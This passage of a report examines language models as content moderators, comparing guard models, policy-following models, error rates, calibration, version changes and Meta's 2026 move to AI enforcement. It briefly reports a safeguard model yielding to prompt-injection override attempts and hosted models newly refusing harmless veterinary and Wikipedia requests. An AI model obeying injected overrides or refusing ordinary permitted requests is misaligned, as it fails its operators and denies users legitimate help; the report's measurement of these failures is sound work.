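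Examples are also expensive. Running GPT-5.6 on all of ModerationBench cost about $63 with the full written policy and $2,000 with typical examples.

### Looking up the relevant rules

A platform could instead look up written guidance for each post, which takes up less of the prompt than a full set of examples. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested this on data from a working safety filter that checks messages to and from language models, not social media posts. They had more than 105,000 short pieces of guidance drawn from past cases. Each piece describes when it applies, a common mistake and the right decision. For each message, software added the ten most relevant pieces to the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

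| Added to the prompt | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Risky messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Ten retrieved rules | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| A fixed summary of common rules | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Random rules | 4.4% | 9.1% |

Retrieved rules prevented about 29 misses among 934 risky messages and added about 4 wrongful flags among 566 harmless ones. They also greatly improved the model's choice of category. The added wrongful flags were few in this test, but at the same rates they would outnumber the prevented misses if fewer than about 18% of messages were risky.

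Some wrongful flags came from rules that nearly applied to the message. In one message, someone described crying at a desk from exhaustion without anyone noticing. The model classified it correctly without retrieved guidance, but flagged it as a mental health risk after the software retrieved guidance about loneliness. Another message asked whether a poor family background affects dating, and a broad rule about social groups led the model to label it discrimination. These errors occurred even though the prompt included an instruction to use retrieved guidance only when relevant. Sun and Zhang attribute them to rules with overly broad triggers or missing exemptions.

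### Guard models and Bluesky's policy

Majumdar and colleagues compared two guard models, which are trained to separate safe content from unsafe, with general-purpose models from the same families. This table shows the results on the random posts, with counts inferred as before, and on the safe posts.

| | Caught (of 24) | Wrongly flagged (of 964) | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own rules | 10 | 104 | 15.3% |
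| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 20 | 46 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 23 | 315 | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 21 | 75 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard missed more violations and wrongly flagged more content than Llama 4, the model Meta built it from. Replacing its own rules with Bluesky's helped, but the model still often let through insults and nudity that the policy explicitly covers. Meta trained it on one fixed list of harms, mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and that training seems hard to override with a prompt.

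Shieldstral's makers, by contrast, designed it to follow any policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. The software compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no", *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

Bluesky's policy has ten labels for violations, so Majumdar and colleagues asked ten questions about each post and flagged it if any score was above 0.5. Small error rates add up over ten questions. If a model wrongly answered "yes" to 4% of the questions about harmless posts, independently each time, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34% of those posts, close to the 33% that Shieldstral wrongly flagged.

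The comparison is unfair to Shieldstral in other ways. The paper describes Mistral as Shieldstral's base model, but the Mistral models it lists have 24 billion parameters. Shieldstral's makers started from Ministral-3B, which has 3 billion. They also trained it on instructions that state how strict to be, from lenient to "flag borderline cases". The researchers kept the default threshold and supplied the policy as the instruction. A higher threshold or a more lenient instruction might have prevented many wrongful flags.

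Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on its makers' own test of how well it adapts to new policies. The test uses pairs of texts written by a language model. In the pair printed in the paper, one text describes physical violence, the other describes a kidnapping, and the question is about physical violence. This pair tests the useful skill of telling one harm from another, but a moderator of random posts mostly has to tell harm from ordinary conversation.

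### Training a model to follow any policy

Other developers have tried to train models to read the policy instead of relying on a general idea of harm. Under the task definition in *SingGuard* (2026), a model may pass a risky text if no rule in the current policy covers it. To teach a model to follow the policy it is given, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, paired the same texts with contradictory policies. One hate speech policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, and another only violent threats against a few. The right answer for a text changes with the policy, so a model can't learn to flag whatever sounds hateful.

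The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. Its makers compared it with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The first three rows come from their own test data, and the last comes from an outside dataset.

| | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 64% | 89% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 100% | 17% |
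| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 91% | 78% |

GPT-4o flagged too much under the toxicity policies and far too little under the harassment ones, while CoPE's errors were more balanced. Both models had an F1 of 84% on the outside data, so CoPE's advantage on its makers' data may partly reflect training on other versions of the same policies. Its makers also left out some of the hardest rules to apply, those that require a model to infer the author's intentions.

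OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also improved on its base model. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version correctly applied several policies at once to 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the base model. The scores are low partly because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, the scores would mean about 86% and 80% accuracy per policy. OpenAI also doesn't separate missed violations from wrongful flags, so the improvement could be in either.

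Extra training made the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard less resistant to prompt injection in a test. It resisted messages that tried to override its instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its base model. The test used chats, and OpenAI doesn't intend the model for chat.

Training a model to follow changing policies seems to work better than training it on one fixed list, but most of the evidence comes from the developers of such models. Shieldstral did much worse on Bluesky than in its developers' test. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard.

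### Can a prompt replace moderators' judgment?

Palla and colleagues warn that a policy in a prompt has to convey everything by itself. A badly worded sentence in the prompt can affect every post it applies to, whereas a few bad labels among a classifier's thousands of training examples do little damage. The platform may not notice the problem until it compares the model's decisions with people's.

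The CoPE team caught some of these problems early by having a language model rewrite each policy in different words. They labelled the same texts under both versions, looked at the texts where the verdicts differed and revised the policy, repeating this until the verdicts nearly always matched. Because the model is sensitive to wording, differing verdicts can reveal ambiguous passages. The method can't find a passage that the model misreads in the same way under both wordings, so a platform still needs some human labels.

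Neumann and colleagues raised a deeper objection in July 2026, arguing that moderation is a form of community government, in which moderators debate hard cases, users can appeal and rules change as the community does. A prompt provides none of this, and a model can't be held responsible for its verdicts. They also fear that volunteers will lose their expertise if they stop applying the rules themselves, and that communities will reword their rules to suit the model. They conclude that models should only help people decide.

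The best reply is that most moderation on large platforms involves little deliberation anyway. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that frontline reviewers are mostly not allowed to use discretion, because platforms want thousands of them to reach the same verdict. Policy teams can examine only a tiny fraction of cases closely. Willner and Chakrabarti add that models should stay more consistent than large teams of people as the number of posts grows. (Both men work at Zentropi, the company behind CoPE.)

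This is a good argument for replacing a reviewer who already works from a checklist, but a much weaker one for replacing a subreddit's volunteers, who can change a rule after a hard case. The point about appeals also still stands, because they matter even when the first decision was routine.

A platform could use a model for clear cases and leave the rest to people. With similar examples in the prompt, Jev's stated confidence was at least 0.8 for 72% of ModerationBench posts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. People would judge the other 28% of posts. Users could get the wrong 6% of confident verdicts corrected only if they had someone to appeal to.

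## The same posts, opposite errors: differences between models and versions

GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged more than twice as many random posts as Gemini 3.5 when both had the same Bluesky policy in the prompt. A platform that switches models, or accepts a provider's update, can therefore change what its users may post without changing its rules.

### Which way a model errs

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on about 1,400 texts from seven existing datasets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts from each. Four datasets (BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard and Aegis) consist mainly of requests to chatbots, some with replies. Ethics describes moral and immoral actions. Only ToxiChat, which draws on Reddit conversations, and ToxiGen, which contains statements about social groups, resemble social media posts.

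Each model answered A to flag a text or B to let it through. Hu then calculated an error-direction score:

error direction = false-positive rate − miss rate

The score is the share of harmless texts a model wrongly flags minus the share of harmful texts it misses. It ranges from −1 for a model that flags nothing to +1 for one that flags everything. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 84.8% of harmless texts and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, so it scores +0.77. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless texts and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, so it scores −0.44.

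| | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Error direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | +0.77 | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | +0.30 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | +0.20 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | +0.10 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% | −0.10 | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | −0.11 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% | −0.19 | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | −0.44 | 68% |

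On a balanced set, accuracy depends only on the sum of the two error rates, while the score depends on the difference between them. Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini are two points apart in accuracy, but Gemma wrongly flagged nearly five times as many texts as GPT-4.1 mini, which missed more than three times as many violations as Gemma. The score doesn't measure accuracy, since a perfect model and a coin toss both score zero.

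Models that wrongly flagged less generally missed more, though Gemma did better than Mistral on both. Hu also tested four guard models, two of which had much higher rates of missed harm than of wrongful flags. ShieldGemma missed 50% and wrongly flagged 4%, and Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and wrongly flagged 5%. The guard models on Bluesky instead made too many wrongful flags.

### Swapping A and B

The scores barely changed when Hu repeated the test with three random seeds, and leaving out any one dataset didn't change the order of the five main models. Whether a model leaned toward missed violations or wrongful flags could still differ between datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B missed nothing on XSTest but missed 47% of the immoral actions in Ethics.

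Another check casts more doubt on the headline result. Hu swapped the two letters, so that B meant "flag", for four models on three datasets. These are the average scores, calculated from the published rates:

| | A means "flag" | B means "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.81 | +0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.22 | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.37 | +0.24 |

After the answer letters are swapped, Llama and OLMo have almost the same score. Llama seems to favour A and OLMo seems to favour B, whatever the letters stand for. Hu attributes this kind of bias to Gemma and OLMo, whose direction reversed, but Llama's false-positive rate on these datasets also fell from 88% to 37%. Much of the difference between Llama and OLMo may therefore come from the answer format. Llama still flags much more readily than OLMo when the scores are averaged over both letter orders (+0.54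 versus −0.07).

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 80% of its verdicts at 80% confidence are correct. Platforms need this if they want to act automatically on confident verdicts and send the rest to people. Hu took the probability that each model gave its chosen letter, sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps:

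calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The calibration error was 0.37 for Llama and 0.13 for OLMo, which had the lowest of the five main models even though it missed the most harm. These averages don't show that each model was overconfident mainly on one type of text. Llama's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 0.31 on harmful texts and 0.06 on harmless ones.

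All six open models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant, reduced their calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama the best constant was about 9, which turns a confidence of 99% (log-odds of 4.6) into about 62%. The scaling can't reverse a verdict, because it never moves a probability across 50%, and it doesn't change which verdicts are least confident. If people reviewed the least confident half, the error rate on the rest would fall from 17% to 8% for Gemma, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

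A correction fitted on a balanced set, where half the posts are harmful, also fails when violations are rare. A 90% chance of harm on that set means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of posts are harmful and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 9 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18, a chance of about 16%.

### GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

Two versions of one model can differ as much as models from two companies. In the experiment on 95 Reddit communities, Kumar and colleagues ran the same comments and prompts through the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Median recall fell from 63% to 40% and median accuracy from 68% to 63%, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%.

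These figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 21% to about 8%. The next table compares the two versions on 1,000 comments, first with half of them violating and then with 2%. The counts are approximate.

| | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half violating, March | 315 | 185 | 105 | 71% |
| Half violating, June | 200 | 300 | 41 | 66% |
| 2% violating, March | 13 | 7 | 206 | 79% |
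| 2% violating, June | 8 | 12 | 80 | 91% |

The same update lowers accuracy by 5 points on the balanced set and raises it by 12 on the realistic one. The June version caught about a third fewer violations, which neither accuracy figure shows.

The update may not have made GPT-3.5 any worse at recognising violations. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It measures the ability as:

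*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For March, *d*′ is 0.33 + 0.81 = 1.14, and for June it is −0.25 + 1.39 = 1.14. On these rough figures, GPT-3.5 had become more reluctant to flag, but its *d*′ had not changed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't explain why it had become more reluctant.

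### Updates in 2025 and 2026

More recent updates have also shifted the balance of errors, sometimes towards more flags. In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) gave four models, successive versions of Gemini and GPT, the same 2,000 English jokes and the same prompt. Newer models have since replaced all four. Human annotators had judged 1,083 of the jokes harmful, including one that compares the teller's wife to treasure because finding her takes a map and a shovel. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and may be off by one or two.

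| | Harmful jokes missed | Safe jokes wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 275 → 398 | 35 → 8 | 84.5% → 79.7% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 229 → 124 | 47 → 70 | 86.2% → 90.3% |

Gemini became more lenient and GPT became stricter. The newer Gemini is less accurate on these jokes, more than half of which are harmful, but it would make fewer errors than the older one if harmful jokes were rare. If only 2% of jokes were harmful, the newer version would make about 16 errors per 1,000 jokes and the older one about 42. Part of Gemini's shift may come from its content filter, because the researchers counted empty replies as "harmful" verdicts.

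Model versions also differed widely in tests of other kinds of judgment. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review research papers. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 would have accepted 21%. Changing the prompt moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions of the same model was at least 43 points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested essay marking and found that all five updates changed how severe the marks were. One update to Claude Sonnet moved the marks by 45 points in one direction, and the next moved them by 133 points in the other.

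An update can also change very little. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared OpenAI's old moderation service with its successor on texts written by language models. F1 was 0.838 for both, and precision and recall differed by about two points or less. But the researchers chose the best cut-off for each service separately. The newer service's F1 dropped quickly on either side of its best cut-off, so an operator who kept the old cut-off might have seen a larger change.

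Models sometimes change without a new version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model behaved differently in August than in June under the same version name, and had begun refusing two veterinary questions. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text. GPT-4.1's refusals on pages about Israel rose substantially within two weeks in 2025, without an announcement. OpenAI's separate moderation service stayed constant between public updates. The study is only indirect evidence about moderation, because the models were asked to repeat text rather than judge it, and GPT-4.1 often gave the text's length as its reason for refusing.

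### Which groups a change affects

An operator also needs to know whose posts a change affects. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful. The hateful sentences combined the names of 125 groups with insults and calls for harm. Their average score ranged from 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service to 0.51 for Perspective.

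The averages ranged from 0.94 for Mistral's service to 0.42 for OpenAI's on hateful sentences about "woke people", and from 0.97 to 0.59 on those about Christians. The systems agreed more on sexual orientation, race and gender than on education, class or interest groups such as animal rights activists.

These gaps may exaggerate how often the verdicts differed, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every system. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that Mistral's service flags sentences scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. OpenAI's service would flag a sentence scoring 0.5 and Mistral's would not, which is the reverse of what the averages suggest.

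Some of the disagreement is over what should count as hate speech. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's gave about 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat high scores for these sentences as false positives, but many platforms would want to remove praise of the Klan. The prompts for the general-purpose models deliberately gave no definition of hate speech, so the test measures each model's default standard, not how well it would follow a platform's standard.

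*Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial services, used existing datasets with human labels. HateXplain consists of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, while much of the hate in SBIC is only implied. The next table gives the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, followed by the share of hateful posts missed.

| | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
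| Google | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Four of the five services erred towards wrongful flags on the first dataset and towards missed violations on the second. Which error a model tends to make therefore depends on the posts as well as on the model.

The services flagged too many harmless posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong. The services more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Both errors affected LGBTQIA+ people, because the services reacted to words such as "gay" but missed hate expressed without them.

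The problem is partly due to the cut-offs. On ToxiGen, Perspective would score a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful statements. A lower cut-off would have caught more. Operators have little help in choosing cut-offs because Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI don't fully document their services' models and updates.

### What to measure before changing a model

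An operator should run the old and new models on the same recent posts, with the exact prompt and answer format it will use. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research on "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which can occur even when the overall score improves. On the jokes, GPT-5.2 made 82 fewer errors than GPT-4o, but it must have flagged at least 23 safe ones that GPT-4o had passed.

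People need to label only the posts on which the two models disagree to find out how the number of each error changes. Suppose the models disagree on 220 of 10,000 posts (the numbers are invented):

| | Posts | Violating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old model flags | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| Only the new model flags | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The new model makes 95 fewer wrongful flags but misses 5 more violations. Accuracy rises by 0.9 points, but that figure doesn't show the extra misses. The operator should also break the results down by rule and by the group a post mentions, because a small overall change can hide a large change for a few people.

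This comparison doesn't give either model's recall, because both may miss the same violation. If 2% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 violations, so measuring recall requires a separate set of known violations.

The operator then has to decide how much each error matters. If a missed violation counts λ times as much as a wrongful flag, and *p* is the share of posts that are violating, Hu's formula for the expected cost per post is:

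cost = (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate + *p* × λ × miss rate

If both errors count equally, the error rates in *Safety-Flag* favor GPT-4.1 mini over Gemma unless more than 55% of posts are violating. If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrongful flag, Gemma becomes the better choice above about 11%. Equal weighting can also lead to absurd choices. Hu finds that OLMo makes the fewest errors of the six open models when harmful content is rare, but when 2% of posts are harmful, it misjudges 11% of all posts, while a system that never flagged anything would misjudge 2%.

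## Meta's move to AI enforcement in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is handing many of its human reviewers' decisions to AI, on a far larger scale than in any of the experiments. It has released some favourable averages, while users and political campaigns have documented wrongful restrictions. Neither shows how many errors Meta's language models make.

### What Meta announced

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The systems would take on repetitive work, such as reviewing graphic content, and areas like scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, and the rules would stay the same.

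Meta does not say that these systems are language models, either in the announcement or in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which describes how the company tests them. But Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as "built on large language models", and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) calls the system "LLM-based". The Board has had early, confidential access to the system.

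Language models are clearly part of the system, but they may not be all of it. One of Meta's examples is an AI that recognised a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Ordinary security software can look for the same signs. Meta doesn't specify which of its examples involve a language model, so a mistake by "Meta's AI" may not be a mistake by a language model. It also doesn't specify whether the models read its written policy in a prompt, as in the Bluesky tests.

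### From screening the queue to deciding cases

Two years earlier, Google had tried a more limited role for language models. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models*, proposed several ways for a model to assist human raters. One was to remove clearly permitted content from the queue so that raters could spend their time on the rest. In a pilot on a real review queue, their techniques improved the use of raters' capacity by 41.5% and raised precision and recall by 9 to 11 percentage points.

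A model that only screens the queue can cause missed violations, because nobody reviews the posts it clears. It can't remove a post by itself, since every post it flags goes to a person.

Meta was using language models in a similar way by May 2025. WYSU (2025) reports that Meta used them to remove some posts from review when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. Meta also said that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

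By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of all review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). Meta aimed for at least 90% automation for some types of violation by the end of the year. The Decoder's summary of the same report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the first half of the change to 2025. Once a model replaces the reviewer, its wrongful flags can lead to posts being taken down.

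### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta's main evidence for the change is its claim that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations, as quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta attributed these figures to its "latest tests" in November, but a spokesman had already given them in July.

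It isn't clear what "13% fewer mistakes" measures. It could be the number of wrongful removals or the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly (all invented numbers). A model that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 990. If the number of wrongful removals falls by 13%, the model makes 87. If the share falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, the model removes about 1,084 posts, 94 of them wrongly, which is only 6% fewer wrongful removals than the reviewers made.

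"10% more violations" is just as hard to interpret without the total number of violations. If reviewers caught 900 out of 1,000, the model would catch 990, reducing missed violations from 100 to 10. If there were 3,000 in total, it would reduce missed violations from 2,100 to 2,010.

The 13% claim also depends on which labels are treated as correct. Meta compares its models' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", so these reviewers may also have supplied those labels. That would be sensible, but a small change in how reviewers label content can outweigh a 13% difference. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this apparent increase of about half to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled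 the samples.

Meta also hasn't said how common violations were in its tests. A test on user-reported posts would contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary posts do, and GPT-3.5's precision on Reddit fell from 83% to 6% when the test data contained a realistic share of violations.

Finally, an average can hide a language in which the model does worse. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes on English posts and 20 on Swahili posts, while the model made 80 and 24, the model would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 20% more in Swahili. This is a concern for Meta because it says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before. Meta did not break down its claim by language.

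The March announcement also gives some more specific results. In early tests, the AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. That would be a large improvement in both kinds of error, though Meta again gives no counts. Meta also says that user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. This is little evidence about wrongful flags, because a system that also banned many harmless fan accounts could produce the same fall.

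### When more decisions mean more wrongful removals

Even if the model is more accurate than people on every kind of post, it can wrongly remove more posts in total. Meta says its new systems can increase capacity in any language as needed. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 20 of every 1,000 permitted posts they check, and the model reduces this rate by 13%:

| | Permitted posts checked | Wrongly removed per 1,000 | Wrongful removals |
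|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Model, same volume | 1,000,000 | 17.4 | 17,400 |
| Model, 15% more posts | 1,150,000 | 17.4 | 20,010 |
| Model, three times as many posts | 3,000,000 | 17.4 | 52,200 |

Checking about 15% more posts would cancel the improvement, because 1 / 0.87 is about 1.15. Beyond that point, the number of wrongful removals would rise even though the system is more accurate. The extra checks might still be worthwhile, because they would also catch more violations.

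In 2025 Meta narrowed its automated enforcement to focus on illegal and severe content, and reported fewer mistakes. Social Media Today points out that removing less content would reduce mistakes even if accuracy did not improve. Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%, which probably left more of it online.

Meta reported in late 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced, but the number of errors was still large. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the company's counts for the third quarter of that year as more than 36.5 million wrongful flags on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to one in ten Facebook removals and about one in eight on Instagram may have been wrong.

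These counts cover all the moderation methods Meta used at the time, including people and older classifiers, so the 13% can't be applied to them directly. Even if it could, about 46 million wrongful flags a quarter would remain.

Software can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Meta says that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Such an episode would barely change a quarterly average, although many users might lose posts.

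### Account bans in July

The errors that reached the news in 2026 mostly involved whole accounts rather than single posts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, summarises several cases that *The New York Times* had reported in July. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. A week later it rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't request another review.

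Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. If they posted such material, Meta's software may have classified the content correctly but penalized the wrong person. More accurate classification wouldn't have prevented that error, though better detection of stolen accounts might have.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. No published evidence contradicts this, so these cases don't show that a language model made a mistake. They also don't support Meta's claim about the new systems. The older tools were evidently still banning people in the month Meta announced the new ones.

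Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin describes the rejection of Hanson's appeal as automated. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review of appeals and an explanation of Meta's bans. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, as saying that users often find the appeal process "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

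### Restrictions during two elections

On September 23, during Brazil's presidential campaign, Meta disabled President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Facebook page and restricted the advertising account linked to his campaign. Meta gave his party no reason, according to *Meta Blocks President Lula's Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* (Cunha, 2026). The page was back within two days. In October Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro.

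Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Wallace reports that Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* found internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which would be surprising for ordinary glitches. It also said that Meta had not explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, although the court had required it to.

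The campaign's complaint included one clear error by Meta's automatic translation, which turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!" But nothing published shows that a language model decided to restrict Lula's accounts.

In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, for about 90 minutes on October 17. The coalition was holding a national day of action to encourage early voting. Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that Meta's network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts.

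If Stone's second explanation is right, the language model involved was the suspected visitor rather than the moderator. Security software that detects automated browsing reacts to how an account behaves and doesn't need to judge whether its posts break a rule, so the parent comment or a better definition of hate speech would not have helped.

Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally at the time. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that Instagram's notice cited its standards on "account integrity" and that the page was back by early the next morning. According to Wallace, Meta blamed an error in its automated systems, but this doesn't establish whether a language model was involved.

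*Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Board criticised Meta over both the No Kings and Brazil cases. The harm came largely from the timing, but a 90-minute suspension counts as one wrongful flag in the statistics whether it happens on a quiet morning or at the height of a protest. Meta later told the Brazilian court that people would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This could shorten a suspension for a campaign, but it does not help a small business like the Hansons'.

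### What Meta's employees report

On November 25 *The Guardian* published accounts from Meta employees, which Harrison Dupré summarises. The employees said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. One employee had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

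Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that claims of political bias are baseless. It repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Results can improve on average while getting worse in some languages, as in the Swahili example. Employees who handle complaints also hear about the errors but not the correct decisions, so their experience is poor evidence of the overall error rate, though better evidence that wrongful removals have become harder to fix. That problem may come as much from the job cuts as from the models, and an accuracy test wouldn't detect it.

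### What appeals can reveal

Meta's assurance that people can appeal mainly addresses wrongful removals, since someone whose harmless post disappears usually notices and has a reason to complain. When an abusive post stays up, its author has no reason to object. The person it targets can report it but might never see it, and members of a private hate group are unlikely to report each other.

Appeals don't give a reliable count of wrongful flags. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 10,000 posts, 30% of the owners appeal, and reviewers restore 70% of the appealed posts. Meta would find 2,100 of its mistakes. If it made appealing so difficult that only 10% of owners tried, it would find 700, a drop of two thirds with no improvement in moderation. A language model that reviewed its own removals might also repeat its original mistakes, so fewer appeals would succeed and its moderation would look more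 accurate than it was.

The share of appeals that succeed isn't a substitute for precision either, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Some will be certain they did nothing wrong, while others know they broke a rule and hope to win anyway.

Finding missed violations requires examining content that stayed up. Meta does this when it samples views to estimate prevalence. It estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.15–0.16% of views on Facebook in late 2025, so a random sample of 10,000 views would include only about 15 examples.

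Meta is starting to use AI for this measurement as well. That would make larger samples affordable, but the estimate could be too low if the measuring model and the enforcing model make similar errors. A coded insult that both models missed would stay up and also be left out of the estimate of violations that stayed up. To catch such cases, people would need to check a random sample of the posts that the measuring model labels harmless.

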